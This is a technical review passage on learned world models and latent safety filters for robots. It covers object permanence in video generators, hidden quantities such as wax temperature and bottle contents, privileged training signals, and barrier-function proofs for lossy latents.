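An object's state can also be hidden because the object is out of view. A latent then has to retain that state and keep updating it, since a kettle goes on heating while the robot faces away.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 video generators, which take a starting image and an instruction and produce a video of what happens next. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. By the time the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. The test covers 25 kinds of scene, in which an object moves, changes in place (for example by folding or tipping over), does both, or does neither.

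One vision-language model first checks whether the object left the view and returned clearly enough to judge. Another then answers yes-or-no questions about the object's position and state, and the score is the average probability it assigns to the correct answers. Uninformed answers would score 0.5.

Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos passed the first check, often because the camera never looked away. Among the 15 models with enough usable videos, the score for the returning object's state ranged from 0.445 to 0.695. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to show a returning object in the state it was in when the camera looked away. Changes in place were the hardest, lowering the score by 0.068 on average, while adding a movement raised it by 0.038. Larger models did no better, and in one family the score fell from 0.657 to 0.621 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

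These scores don't isolate the effect of looking away. Eleven of the 15 models scored higher on the returning object's state than on the state of objects in plain view. The two scores cover different sets of videos, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the absolute scores partly reflect a general difficulty with changing objects. The judging seems sound, since it reversed the human verdict on state in only eight of 136 comparisons. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such judges rate whether a reappearance looks natural and can't check where an object actually went. This objection is strongest for scenes with several moving objects.

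Other benchmarks had similar results. In *MemoBench* (2026), no model scored above 0.6 on making objects reappear, and some looked consistent only because their videos barely moved. *WorldMemBench* (2026) compared ways of choosing which past frames to give a model, and found that recent frames plus frames of the same view led to better scores on most memory measures than the full history did. This suggests that part of the problem is finding the relevant evidence.

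All three benchmarks judge the generated video, not the latent. A model might represent the state correctly but generate the wrong video, or generate a plausible video by guessing. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for this kind of hidden information in models that generate human motion. Predicting balance and flight from the internal layers together with the model's current estimate of the motion raised R² by at most 0.01 over using the estimate alone. That is some reason to trust outputs as a guide to what a model represents internally, but the study did not involve memory.

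### A ball in a closed box

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) examined the latent directly. They hid a moving ball from a frozen V-JEPA 2 and compared the predicted latent for the hidden region with the latents of two real scenes, one with the ball and one without. At the moment of hiding, the prediction from the middle-sized of three model versions was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. A quarter of a second later, it was closer in none. For the largest version, the share fell from 98% to 17%. When the ball was stationary, the middle-sized version's share was higher, at 41% on average. The prediction retained some trace of the moving ball, but too little to change the result of the comparison.

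When a box closed over the ball, a probe on the encoder's latent still identified what was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip, but the same probe found the ball in 2% of the predictor's outputs after half a second. A filter that reads the current latent could therefore detect the ball, while one that simulates ahead with the predictor would lose it. When real hands closed over a coin, the encoder's latent mostly lost the coin.

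Xie and Alanwar repaired the predictor with 3,000 training steps on synthetic scenes of balls in boxes, after which it kept the ball in every case. But the predictor seemed to have learned to place a ball in the hidden region regardless of what it had seen, because it did so even when the last frames showed that region empty. If the hidden object is a hazard, this error makes a safety filter too cautious. If the object is what makes the scene safe, such as a blade guard that someone has since removed, the filter would let the robot reach in.

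## Hot wax and an opaque bottle

A latent with a good enough memory could have retained information about the ball in the box, since the ball was in plain view until the box closed over it. A color camera pointed at a pan of wax shows some effects of the temperature but never the temperature itself. Kim and colleagues built two robot tasks around quantities the camera does not show, the temperature of the wax and the contents of an opaque bottle. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, and that version also includes a simulation in which the researchers control exactly what the camera shows.

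### Two gaps

A latent has an estimation gap if it does not determine whether the limit is broken now. For example, overheated wax can look the same as wax that is only warm, so a safe and an unsafe state map to the same latent. A latent has a prediction gap if it reveals a failure only once the failure has happened. Spilled rice is easy to see, but a full opaque bottle looks just like an empty one until someone tilts it. The latent then determines whether rice has spilled, but not whether tilting the bottle will spill it.

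A prediction gap is harder to notice. A failure classifier tested on recorded images of spills will work, because every spill in the recordings is visible. The gap appears only when the world model has to predict the result of an action from images taken before the action. Kim and colleagues therefore test the observations, the latent and the predicted latents separately.

### A vehicle that stays on the hot plate

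In the simulation, a vehicle drives on a plane with a round hot plate in the middle. The vehicle's heat, a number between 0 and 1, rises at a constant rate on the plate and falls twice as fast off it. The vehicle fails if its heat goes above 0.8. In infrared images, it gets brighter as it gets hotter. In color images, it looks the same while it is on the plate, and an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves.

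Kim and colleagues trained one latent safety filter on color images and another on both color and infrared images, then started the vehicle on the plate, with the vehicle cool and at rest. The vehicle can get off the plate from the center in about 0.75 seconds. With the filter trained on both, the vehicle accelerated away before overheating. With the color-only filter, the vehicle stayed on the plate until it burned.

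This follows from the formula for the safety value V. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 to a vehicle that does not look burnt and −1 to one that does. If the vehicle stays, every predicted latent looks unburnt, so the lowest score ahead is 1. If it leaves, the latent does not determine whether it will come off burnt. If a fifth of such vehicles in the training data came off burnt, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Staying has the higher value, as it would for any share of burnt vehicles above zero. The backup policy therefore correctly maximizes V by staying, which causes the failure it was supposed to prevent.

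A longer history would help only partly. A model could count the steps spent on the plate, but to estimate the heat it would also need the starting heat, which Kim and colleagues drew at random.

### Wax that the robot did not lift

A real robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and can move it only up and down. A program labels the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeds 0.75. By then some of the wax has usually visibly melted. The task policy only holds the pan in place, so the filter has to lift it. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 trajectories driven by a human operator and trained on 140 of them.

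The color-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, a lift rate of 15% with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 39%. The filter that used both cameras lifted the pan reliably.

The color-only filter usually did not take over too late. The average brightness at takeover was 0.587, well below the limit, though it varied a lot from trial to trial. But the filter then chose the wrong backup action. In one recording where the operator lifts the pan, the color-only world model predicted the rising pan correctly but classified the predicted result as a failure. A safety value learned from such predictions penalizes lifting.

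The table shows the classifier's error rates on held-out recordings, computed from the error shares that Kim and colleagues report. The model received five steps of history, about 1.7 seconds. It then classified either the current moment or the moments it predicted over the next 16 steps, a little over five seconds. The last row is for the model that had infrared images only during training.

| World model | Safe moments flagged, now | Unsafe moments missed, now | Safe moments flagged, predicted | Unsafe moments missed, predicted |
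|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color images only | 15% | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| Color and infrared images | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Color images, infrared as a training target | 9% | 0% | 9% | 18% |

(For the predictions of the last model, the paper's two kinds of error seem to have changed places. Otherwise 16% of its moments would be unsafe, against 10% for the other two models. The table assumes they were swapped.)

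All three models missed about a fifth of the failures they had to predict, so infrared did not help with those. The color-only model differed mainly in raising more false alarms. This is hard to see in the F1 scores that Kim and colleagues report, because they treat "safe" as the class to detect. The color-only model has an F1 score of 0.92 for the current moment, but a classifier that called every moment safe would score 0.95 on the same data.

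### A lower bound on information

To find out in advance whether a camera is good enough, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between what the camera delivers and the safety label. Nobody can compute this exactly for images, but a probe gives a lower bound. Let X be the encoded image and L the label, as before. The probe is a linear one that returns a probability q(L|X), while p(L|X) is the true probability. Of the two terms in I(L;X) = H(L) − H(L|X), the first is easy to estimate by counting labels, but the second depends on the unknown p. The probe's cross-entropy C, which is the average of −log₂ q(L|X) on held-out data, can stand in for it. The difference between the two is

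C − H(L|X) = average over X of Σ p(L|X) log₂ [p(L|X) / q(L|X)]

This sum runs over the two labels and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. It gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0, and changing the sign reverses the fraction. So C is at least H(L|X), and

I(L;X) ≥ H(L) − C

Dividing by H(L) gives the wax shares from the first section, 0.221 for color images and 0.801 for infrared. Accuracy differed much less, at 0.870 and 0.969.

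Accuracy hides the gap because unsafe moments are rare, as in the wet corridor, and because it counts every mistake equally. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a probe gives an unsafe moment a 99.9% chance of being safe, the loss on that moment is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Averaged over 100 test moments, this one mistake adds 0.1 bits to C, about a fifth of the 0.469 bits available if a tenth of the moments are unsafe.

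An overconfident probe can therefore make an image look less informative than it is. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem with temperature scaling, which divides the probe's raw outputs by a constant fitted on separate data. For the wax, they had only four trajectories for fitting that constant.

Balanced accuracy also reveals the gap found with mutual information. On the wax, it was 0.626 for color and 0.983 with infrared. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, these become 0.25 and 0.97, a wider gap than the one in mutual information. In the simulation, mutual information has the wider gap, with estimates of 0.182 and 0.909 compared with rescaled balanced accuracies of 0.48 and 0.93. The two tasks support the conclusion that an engineer should not rely on plain accuracy.

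The estimates can also be well below the true values. The wax label is computed from the infrared image, so that image determines the label and its true share is 1, but the estimate is 0.801. About a fifth of the information is lost somewhere between the encoder and the probe. The estimate for color images may be too low for the same reason.

Mootz and colleagues point out that the measure also doesn't account for how the missing feature changes over time. Two latents may lack the same number of bits about safety even if one has dropped a quantity that soon fades and the other a quantity that keeps growing.

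### Infrared images in training only

An infrared camera on every robot may be too expensive. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model whose encoder receives only color images but whose decoder rebuilds both the color and the infrared image. After training, the robot needs no infrared camera. Signals like infrared, which here are available in training but not at deployment, are called privileged.

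With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the measured information did not rise. The probe on the encoded color image found 0.15 of the label's entropy, slightly less than the 0.221 for the ordinary color model. The data-processing inequality would suggest this, since training can't add information that the color image lacks.

The improvement is in the part of the model that the probe did not read. Dreamer's latent combines the current image with a memory of earlier images and actions. To rebuild an infrared image it never receives, the model has to predict how brightness changes with time over the plate and how it falls after a lift. These regularities end up in the latent and its dynamics. False alarms fell from 15% to 9% in the table above, still far above the 0.1% of the model with an infrared camera.

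The robot had learned to lift the pan but not when to lift it. It did so at widely varying temperatures, often long before necessary, while the filter with a real infrared camera usually acted just short of the limit. The robot can choose the right action without knowing the temperature because lifting is the safe action at every temperature. States on the same fiber differ in whether the wax has overheated, but they share a best action, and a filter with a backup policy needs only that action to keep the wax safe. However, it interrupts the task too early.

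Safety labels alone had not achieved this. When training the filters, though not the probes, Kim and colleagues let the label error adjust the whole world model, including the encoder, and the color-only model still failed. A label is at most one bit per image and doesn't show how close the wax is to the limit. Infrared images record the temperature of every part of the wax at every moment, whether or not it is near the limit, and collecting them takes only a second camera. Rapid Motor Adaptation, an earlier method with a similar aim, needs the true state during training.

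This result weakens the case for mutual information, which Kim and colleagues proposed as a way to predict when a filter will behave badly. The model with a score of 0.221 lifted the pan three times in 20, while the model with a score of 0.15 lifted it every time. The score measures what one image reveals, but not what a model can learn about the effects of actions.

### A bottle that may be full

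In the second experiment, a robot tilts an opaque bottle, which causes a spill if the bottle contains rice but is harmless if it is empty. The policy proposes 16 commands at a time, about one second of motion. The world model predicts the latents that would follow, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill from each one. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight commands and then plans again. Otherwise it holds still.

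One version of the world model receives color images, and the other also receives readings from touch sensors on the gripper. While the second model predicts ahead, it holds the touch reading fixed at its last real value, so it doesn't use future touch readings.

The color-only model rated a spill unlikely on over half of the action chunks that caused one, but those ratings could still be the best possible from color images. Suppose that 30% of the bottles in the training data are full and that full and empty ones look identical. The best estimate for every bottle is then 30%, so every spill follows a rating of "unlikely".

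Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration to choose the threshold, setting a 12% limit on the share of spill-causing chunks the filter may accept. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the color-only model. Without touch, the robot had to hold still even when the model predicted only a 2% chance of a spill.

This cut the spills. Only 14% of pours from a filled bottle still went ahead, close to the limit. But the color-only filter also blocked most harmless pours. The robot carried out 18% of pours from an empty bottle, compared with 60% with touch.

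The rates of 14% and 18% are close, as expected from a filter that cannot distinguish the bottles. As in the maze, calibration can reduce missed hazards by increasing refusals, but only another source of information, such as touch, can reduce both.

Training the color-only model to rebuild touch readings would probably help little with the bottle, even though infrared targets worked so well for the wax. The best prediction of touch from color would be an average of the readings from full and empty bottles. The states on a fiber also do not share a best action here. The robot should hold still if the bottle is full and pour if it is empty, so it needs to know which is true. It could get some of that information by lifting the bottle first and watching for a slight sag in the arm, if the camera can see one.

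### Privileged signals in other systems

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged signals more extensively. Its agents receive a 64 by 64 image from an onboard camera, and in training they also receive signals such as hazard positions, the goal position and their own velocity. The method trains two world models side by side, one on camera images and one on the privileged signals. The networks that estimate future reward and cost take both latents as input, but the policy takes only the camera-based one, so it can run without the privileged signals.

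Kim and colleagues make the color-based latent rebuild the infrared image directly. In *PIGDreamer*, by Huang and colleagues, another network computes a fuller latent from the camera and the privileged signals together. The decoder rebuilds both from this fuller latent, and a penalty pulls the camera-based latent toward it. Huang and colleagues argue that this is more robust when the privileged signals contain too much for the camera-based latent to rebuild.

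They compared several ways of using the same kind of signals on three simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and a humanoid robot. All methods build on Dreamer and limit the cost of violations during training. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Use of privileged signals | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | None | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Distillation | A privileged teacher policy trains a camera-based one | 1.08 | 11.87 |
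| Informed-Dreamer | Camera-based latent has to rebuild them | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | Also given to the reward, cost and value networks, and to a second policy for exploration | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | Two world models and a penalty that aligns the latents | 10.68 | 4.59 |

Distillation had the worst reward and the worst cost. A teacher that receives the position of every hazard can take a narrow path between two of them, and a student that can't see the hazards will sometimes hit one when it copies that path. Informed-Dreamer, the method most similar to the infrared one, earned less reward than the system without privileged signals, perhaps because targets that can't be predicted from the observations take up model capacity.

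*PIGDreamer* achieved 136% more reward than SafeDreamer with 28% more training time, but its average cost was slightly higher. On these tasks, the privileged signals made the agents more capable but left violations at about the same level. An ablation on another benchmark suggests that the latent matters most, because the privileged value networks brought only a small improvement without the alignment penalty.

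Privileged signals did not help in one task, PointButton1. The agent still did no better when Huang and colleagues also gave it the signals at deployment, so the missing information was not limiting its performance. The survey by Wang and colleagues concludes from such studies that hidden state can harm decisions in the environments studied, but that not every visual ambiguity affects safety.

Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that agents without privileged signals underestimate future costs. Their proof shows that a value computed from the true state is never lower than one computed from partial observations, then applies this result to costs. The result assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest value at each step, which makes sense for rewards but not for costs. Suppose that half of the bottles are full, and that pouring a full one or withholding an empty one costs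 1. With the true state, the robot always decides correctly, so the expected cost is 0. With only color images, the expected cost is 0.5 whichever decision it makes. The estimate from the true state is too low for a robot that will have only the camera. *PIGDreamer* largely avoids this problem because its value networks evaluate the actions of a policy that reads only the camera-based latent.

### Known and unknown unknowns

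A latent can lack information about the bottle's contents in two ways. It may represent that the bottle is either full or empty, but not which. Kim and colleagues call this a known unknown. Or it may not represent the contents at all, which makes them an unknown unknown. Classical control deals with known unknowns. An engineer lists the state variables that matter, such as position, speed and temperature, and an estimator tracks the uncertainty in each. A world model has no such list, and its training does not guarantee that it represents the variables safety depends on.

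The standard way to track a known unknown is a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state given everything observed so far. After an action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′|s′) Σ T(s′|s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in s′, and the sum runs over all states s. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 50% that the bottle is full. It lifts the bottle, and the color images show the arm sagging slightly. If this happens in 70% of lifts with a full bottle and 30% of lifts with an empty one, the belief in "full" rises to 70%. A second sag raises it to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. A filter that uses this belief can block the pour or request another lift.

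Networks can learn to track beliefs without being told to. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to predict future reward in small tasks where the researchers could compute or approximate the true beliefs. In one task, an agent sees a sign at the start of a 50-cell corridor and has to remember it to turn the right way at the end. As the networks improved, the mutual information between their internal state and the belief rose. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 6.67, reached the best possible score.

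Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that wandered at random and had no effect on the reward. The network's information about these variables fell during training. Like the reward-trained latents in the corridor example, such a network can therefore turn a danger that doesn't affect the reward into an unknown unknown.

Between a tracked belief and a missing variable there is a middle case, where the latent does not represent the hidden quantity but its predictions vary because of it. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, study a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may land well or flip over depending on friction, which the cameras don't show. A world model trained on many attempts predicts a spread of next latents for the same motion. Their method, LUCID, plans for the worst outcome within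 that spread:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of min over plausible predictions f of the expected V(z′) }

Here z′ is the next latent under f. The plausible predictions are those close to what the model learned, with the distance limit set by conformal calibration. A separate score rules out latents unlike any in the training data. Without that score, the worst case includes impossible outcomes, and in a simulated task where an arm must tip one block onto another, the robot never finished under the filter. With both limits, failures fell from 54% to 19% for one of the task policies, while a filter that used the average prediction left them at 54%. On the real egg, failures fell from 44% to 13%.

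The worst-case analysis allows a new outcome at every step, although the friction between an egg and a spatula stays roughly the same throughout. A filter that estimated the friction from the egg's first slide could be less cautious.

Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their method cannot recover outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. In the hot plate simulation, the method would make the color-only filter worse because it plans for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average. The worst plausible result of driving off the plate is a vehicle that looks burnt, which scores −1. A vehicle that stays never looks burnt in any prediction, so even its worst case scores 1. The filter already scored staying above leaving, 1 to 0.6, when it planned for the average. Planning for the worst would widen that gap to 1 to −1.

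## When a lossy latent can still support a safety proof

Trial results support the wax and bottle filters, and the bottle filter has a statistical limit on missed spills. A proof would also cover states that no trial visited. But a proof built on a world model is about latents, and engineers need a guarantee that applies to the robot. Control theorists have worked out when such a proof extends to the robot, even if the latent omits part of the state.

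### Barrier functions

The usual tool is a barrier function β, which gives each state a number that is zero or more only if the state is safe. The controller must also keep the number from falling too fast:

dβ/dt ≥ −αβ

Suppose β is the distance to a wall in meters and α = 2. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away and 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away. At distance zero it may not approach at all, so a robot that starts with β ≥ 0 and obeys the rule keeps β ≥ 0. β is a control barrier function if there is always an available action that satisfies the rule. A filter can then choose the action closest to the planner's proposal among those that satisfy the rule.

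Finding such a function gets very hard as the number of state variables grows. Engineers have long tried to avoid this by proving safety for a simple model and carrying the result over to the complex machine. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) describes doing this with a "simulation function" that limits how far the outputs of the two systems can drift apart. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang et al., 2025) does something similar when the simple model is a latent one.

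Their barrier function reads only the latent z = E(x), and their controller enforces the rule on the latent model. Two things can then go wrong. The first is that the latent model mispredicts. Let η be the largest difference, over all relevant states, between how fast the latent really moves and how fast the model predicts it will move. Let K be the most that β can change per unit of movement in the latent. The real rate of change of β can then be worse than the predicted one by at most Kη:

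dβ/dt ≥ −αβ − Kη

At β = −Kη/α the right-hand side is zero, so β can't fall any further. The model error costs a margin of Kη/α.

The second problem is that a latent value can represent both safe and unsafe states. Lutkus and colleagues therefore define an induced safe set, which contains a latent value only if no unsafe state maps to it. This also excludes any safe state that shares a latent value with an unsafe one. They prove that the true system stays safe if every latent value with β ≥ −Kη/α lies in the induced safe set.

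### Two cars

The demonstration of the theorem uses two cars in a plane. The first can move in any direction and has a controller, while the second drives at constant velocity. The full state has six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each car. The latent keeps three variables, the first car's position relative to the second (two numbers) and the first car's heading. It drops the cars' absolute position in the plane and the second car's heading, which the latent model receives separately as a fixed number.

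The cars are safe when they are at least 4.5 units apart. Two states on the same fiber have the same relative position and therefore the same distance, so no fiber mixes safe and unsafe states. This rules out the second problem and leaves only the margin for model error. An unmodeled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second acts on the first car, so η = 1. The barrier function is a distance minus a constant, so K = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the filter has to use a threshold of 5 to guarantee a distance of 4.5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars toward each other, and the first car still reached its goal without coming too close.

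A larger α would shrink the margin, but it lets the car approach faster and so requires it to be able to correct harder.

This latent was designed by hand to suit its safety predicate. With a learned latent, even the first margin can be too large. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compressed the 16 state variables of a simulated quadrotor with a hanging load to eight numbers. Three barrier functions covered the quadrotor's vertical clearance, its sideways clearance and the swing of the load as the quadrotor flew through a gate. Over 547 test steps near the gate, the largest error of the latent model was 2.46. The filter allowed for an error of 0.36 in the vertical barrier, but the theorem required about 2.7, and the other two allowances were also too small. The method therefore did not prove that the quadrotor itself was safe.

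Wu and colleagues encode the whole set of states consistent with the sensor noise and use the lowest barrier value over that set. With this method, the quadrotor passed the gate in five of five flights, compared with one of five when the filter used only the best estimate of the state. This is encouraging but far from a proof, especially since the largest model errors came from extreme swings of the load, which the five flights may not have included.

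### An exact model and an unsafe state

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues study the second problem. They add dynamics to the two-coordinate example from the first section, in which the latent keeps only x₁:

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂
dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

Here u is the control input and z = x₁ is the latent. As before, a state is safe when h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ ≥ 0. Let c = 0, so x₂ never affects x₁, and let a < 0, so x₂ grows on its own. The latent model dz/dt = u is then exact (η = 0). The function β(z) = 1 − z satisfies the barrier rule for any α, so a filter that checks only the latent detects no problem.

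Compare two runs with a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5. Both start at x₁ = 0, and the controller applies u = 0.

- If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there, and h is 1 forever.
- If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ, and h = 1 − 0.005eᵗ. After 5 seconds h is 0.26, after 5.3 seconds it drops below zero, and after 10 seconds it is about −109.

β is 1 throughout both runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the induced safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

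A runtime monitor that reads only latents and inputs cannot distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one, even if it can compute anything from their entire history up to the present. In both runs z is 0 at every moment, and the controller, which reads only z, applies the same input. The monitor therefore gives the same answer in both runs, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

The argument applies to every check downstream of the encoder, including Cao and Bansal's filter. They prove that its prediction errors exceed its uncertainty radius on only a limited share of steps, as long as new trajectories resemble the calibration ones. In the two-variable system, that limit would hold trivially because the prediction error is always zero. They acknowledge that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

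Moving the robot around to see how it reacts wouldn't help either. Any input that depends only on the latent history changes x₁ in the same way in both runs, and the gap in x₂ keeps growing. This goes further than the estimation gaps of Kim and colleagues, where the current observation doesn't reveal the hazard, because here no later observation does either.

### Three conditions

Mootz and colleagues say that a function β certifies safety if β(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable state x. If β is at least zero, the true state is then safe. Because β has one value on each fiber, that value can be no higher than the lowest true safety on the reachable part of the fiber. In the example, h has no lowest value on the fiber over z = 0, so no finite number will do and no certificate exists. The proof uses three properties of the hidden variable:

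- The latent never reveals it, now or later.
- It is unstable.
- True safety falls without limit along the reachable part of a fiber.

If c is not zero, a filter can recover x₂ from the latent using x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. This may be impractical when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the measured dz/dt becomes an error of 2 in x₂. If a is positive, x₂ is stable and stays bounded whenever x₁ is bounded, so a filter can allow for the worst value of x₂ within those bounds.

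The third condition is less obvious, since a hidden variable that grows forever sounds bad enough. But suppose that its effect on safety levels off:

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·tanh(x₂)

Because tanh never exceeds 1, the latent function 1 − z − ℓ is never higher than h, however large x₂ becomes, so it is a valid certificate. With ℓ = 0.5, the filter only has to keep z at or below 0.5. The hidden variable x₂ is still unstable, but its effect on safety is bounded, so the filter does not need to measure it.

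However, the existence of a certificate is a weak requirement. A function that is −1,000 everywhere satisfies the definition if h never falls below −1,000, but it doesn't show that any state is safe. Most quantities in a real machine have physical limits, so the third condition may seldom hold exactly. Engineers also need to know how much of the safe region a certificate covers.

### What the certificate costs

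Mootz and colleagues answer this with the fiber defect, which the first section described in words. For a reference state x_z on each fiber, it is

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x on the fiber over z

States that are safer than the reference don't count, since they do no harm. Let D_max be the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The transfer bound requires that D_max is finite, that β obeys the barrier rule on the latent model, and that β(z) ≤ h(x_z) at each reference state. If the system starts with β at or above −Kη/α, then at every later time

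h(x) ≥ β(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Kη/α + D_max)

The true state shares a fiber with the reference state x_z, so its safety value is at most D(z) below h(x_z), which is at least β(z). By the argument of Lutkus and colleagues, β(z) can't fall below −Kη/α. The true state's safety value is therefore at least −Kη/α − D(z), where Kη/α covers the model's errors about the latent and D(z) covers the information the latent leaves out.

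For example, suppose the two-variable system has b = 1, c = 0, ℓ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, so that the hidden variable is now stable. Suppose also that x₁ stays at 0.5 and x₂ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8.

1. The barrier value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. x₂ moves toward 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds its highest starting value of 0.8.
3. With x₂ = 0 as the reference state, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
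4. The latent model is exact, so the first margin is zero, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

This floor is tight, because a run that starts at x₂ = 0.8 has a true safety of exactly 0.1 at the start. If the hidden variable decays more slowly, it settles at a higher value and the floor drops. These are the results for other values of a, calculated in the same way:

| a | Limit on x₂ | Defect | Barrier value | Floor on true safety |
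|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 | none | infinite | 0.5 | none |

The barrier value is the same in every row, so an engineer can't tell from the latent alone whether a system is safe or will fail.

The last part of the bound, −(Kη/α + D_max), is at best zero, so it does not yet guarantee safety. For a guarantee, the filter has to enforce a stricter barrier that includes both margins, and that barrier must be checked to confirm that it still obeys the rule. In the worked case, this means keeping β at or above 0.4, or x₁ at or below 0.6. The hidden variable then still stays at or below 0.8, so true safety is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. Without the correction, the filter would have allowed x₁ to rise to 1. The robot can no longer enter states with x₁ between 0.6 and 1, including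 the many that are safe because x₂ is small.

Computing the defect exactly requires the true state, the safety function and the reachable set, so Mootz and colleagues used the overlap instead for the maze robot. If the hidden part always decays, though, its dynamics are enough to bound the defect. Suppose it starts within a distance V₀ of zero, decays at a rate of at least a, and receives a push of at most κ from the rest of the system. It then never gets farther from zero than V₀ + κ/a. Two states on a fiber are therefore at most 2(V₀ + κ/a) apart, and the defect is at most that distance times the maximum rate at which the safety function changes along the fiber.

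A latent can omit the temperature of a motor that cools by itself without affecting stability. If heating adds at most 1°C per minute and the motor loses 5% of its excess heat per minute, a motor that starts cold never gets more than 1/0.05 = 20°C above room temperature. If it is safe to touch at that temperature, the latent doesn't need to contain the temperature to support a proof of safety.

The general limit can be very loose. In the worked case, it gives a defect of 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.625) = 1.425, but the actual defect is 0.4. Using 1.425 would lower the floor from 0.1 to −0.925 and make a latent that can support a safety proof look useless.

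### Hidden motion that safety does not depend on

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show almost exactly which latents work. Stabilizing a system requires every mode that does not decay to affect the latent. Safety requires less, because a mode that does not affect the latent can grow harmlessly if the safety function does not depend on it. Suppose the safety function is h(x) = h₀ + w·x, where the vector w holds the weight of each state variable. Mootz and colleagues call h safety-detectable through the encoder if w has no component along any growing mode hidden from the latent. An engineer can check this before training any controller, using one standard matrix decomposition and one multiplication.

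The condition resembles an older one from estimation theory. According to *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (2023), a linear function of the state is "functionally detectable" if every mode decays, shows up in the measurements, or has no effect on the function.

If h is safety-detectable, the defect is finite and every barrier that meets the conditions of the transfer bound carries over to the true system. If h is not safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists. The proof of the second claim compares one run of the system with two companions that start a tiny distance away, in opposite directions along a hidden growing mode. As in the eigenvector test, all three runs have the same latents and inputs. But one companion's safety value rises above the original run's while the other's falls below it, and the gap grows without limit. A certificate would have to stay below the lower companion's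 safety value at all times, which is impossible for a continuous function on a bounded range of latents.

The result assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that the original run does not become safer forever. It also excludes modes that neither grow nor decay, which need separate treatment.

The two cars have a mode of that kind. They can drive off across the plane together forever, and the latent contains nothing about where they are, so a controller using it could not bring them back to a particular spot. But safety depends only on the distance between them, so the defect is zero and the missing position does not affect the safety proof.

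### A cart on a short track

CartPole shows the opposite case. Mootz and colleagues use a track that ends 2 m to either side of the center and define safety as h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. Suppose the latent keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. A controller can balance the pole with these two numbers, and the latent model can be exact because the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position. But the cart can roll off the track while the pole stays upright, and the latent lacks the position needed to detect this.

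In the simulation, two runs started with the pole at the same angle. In the first, the cart started at rest at the center of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 m off center, moving at 0.5 m/s. The two runs had identical latents and model errors throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 small neural encoders to turn the four state variables of CartPole into two numbers. They trained each encoder on recordings of an expert controller that keeps the cart on the track, so that the latent would be predictable and a simple rule could reproduce the expert's actions from it. Half of the encoders had an additional loss, a safety readout, which trained a weighted sum of the two numbers to give the cart's position. Both kinds of encoder imitated the expert equally well. The comparison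 excludes one encoder that lacked the readout and let the cart leave the track.

A bound is usable here if the barrier's maximum value exceeds the sum of the two margins. Otherwise, the bound can't guarantee safety anywhere on the track.

| | Without readout | With readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in cart position read from the latent | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average error of the latent model (η) | 0.96 | 1.29 |
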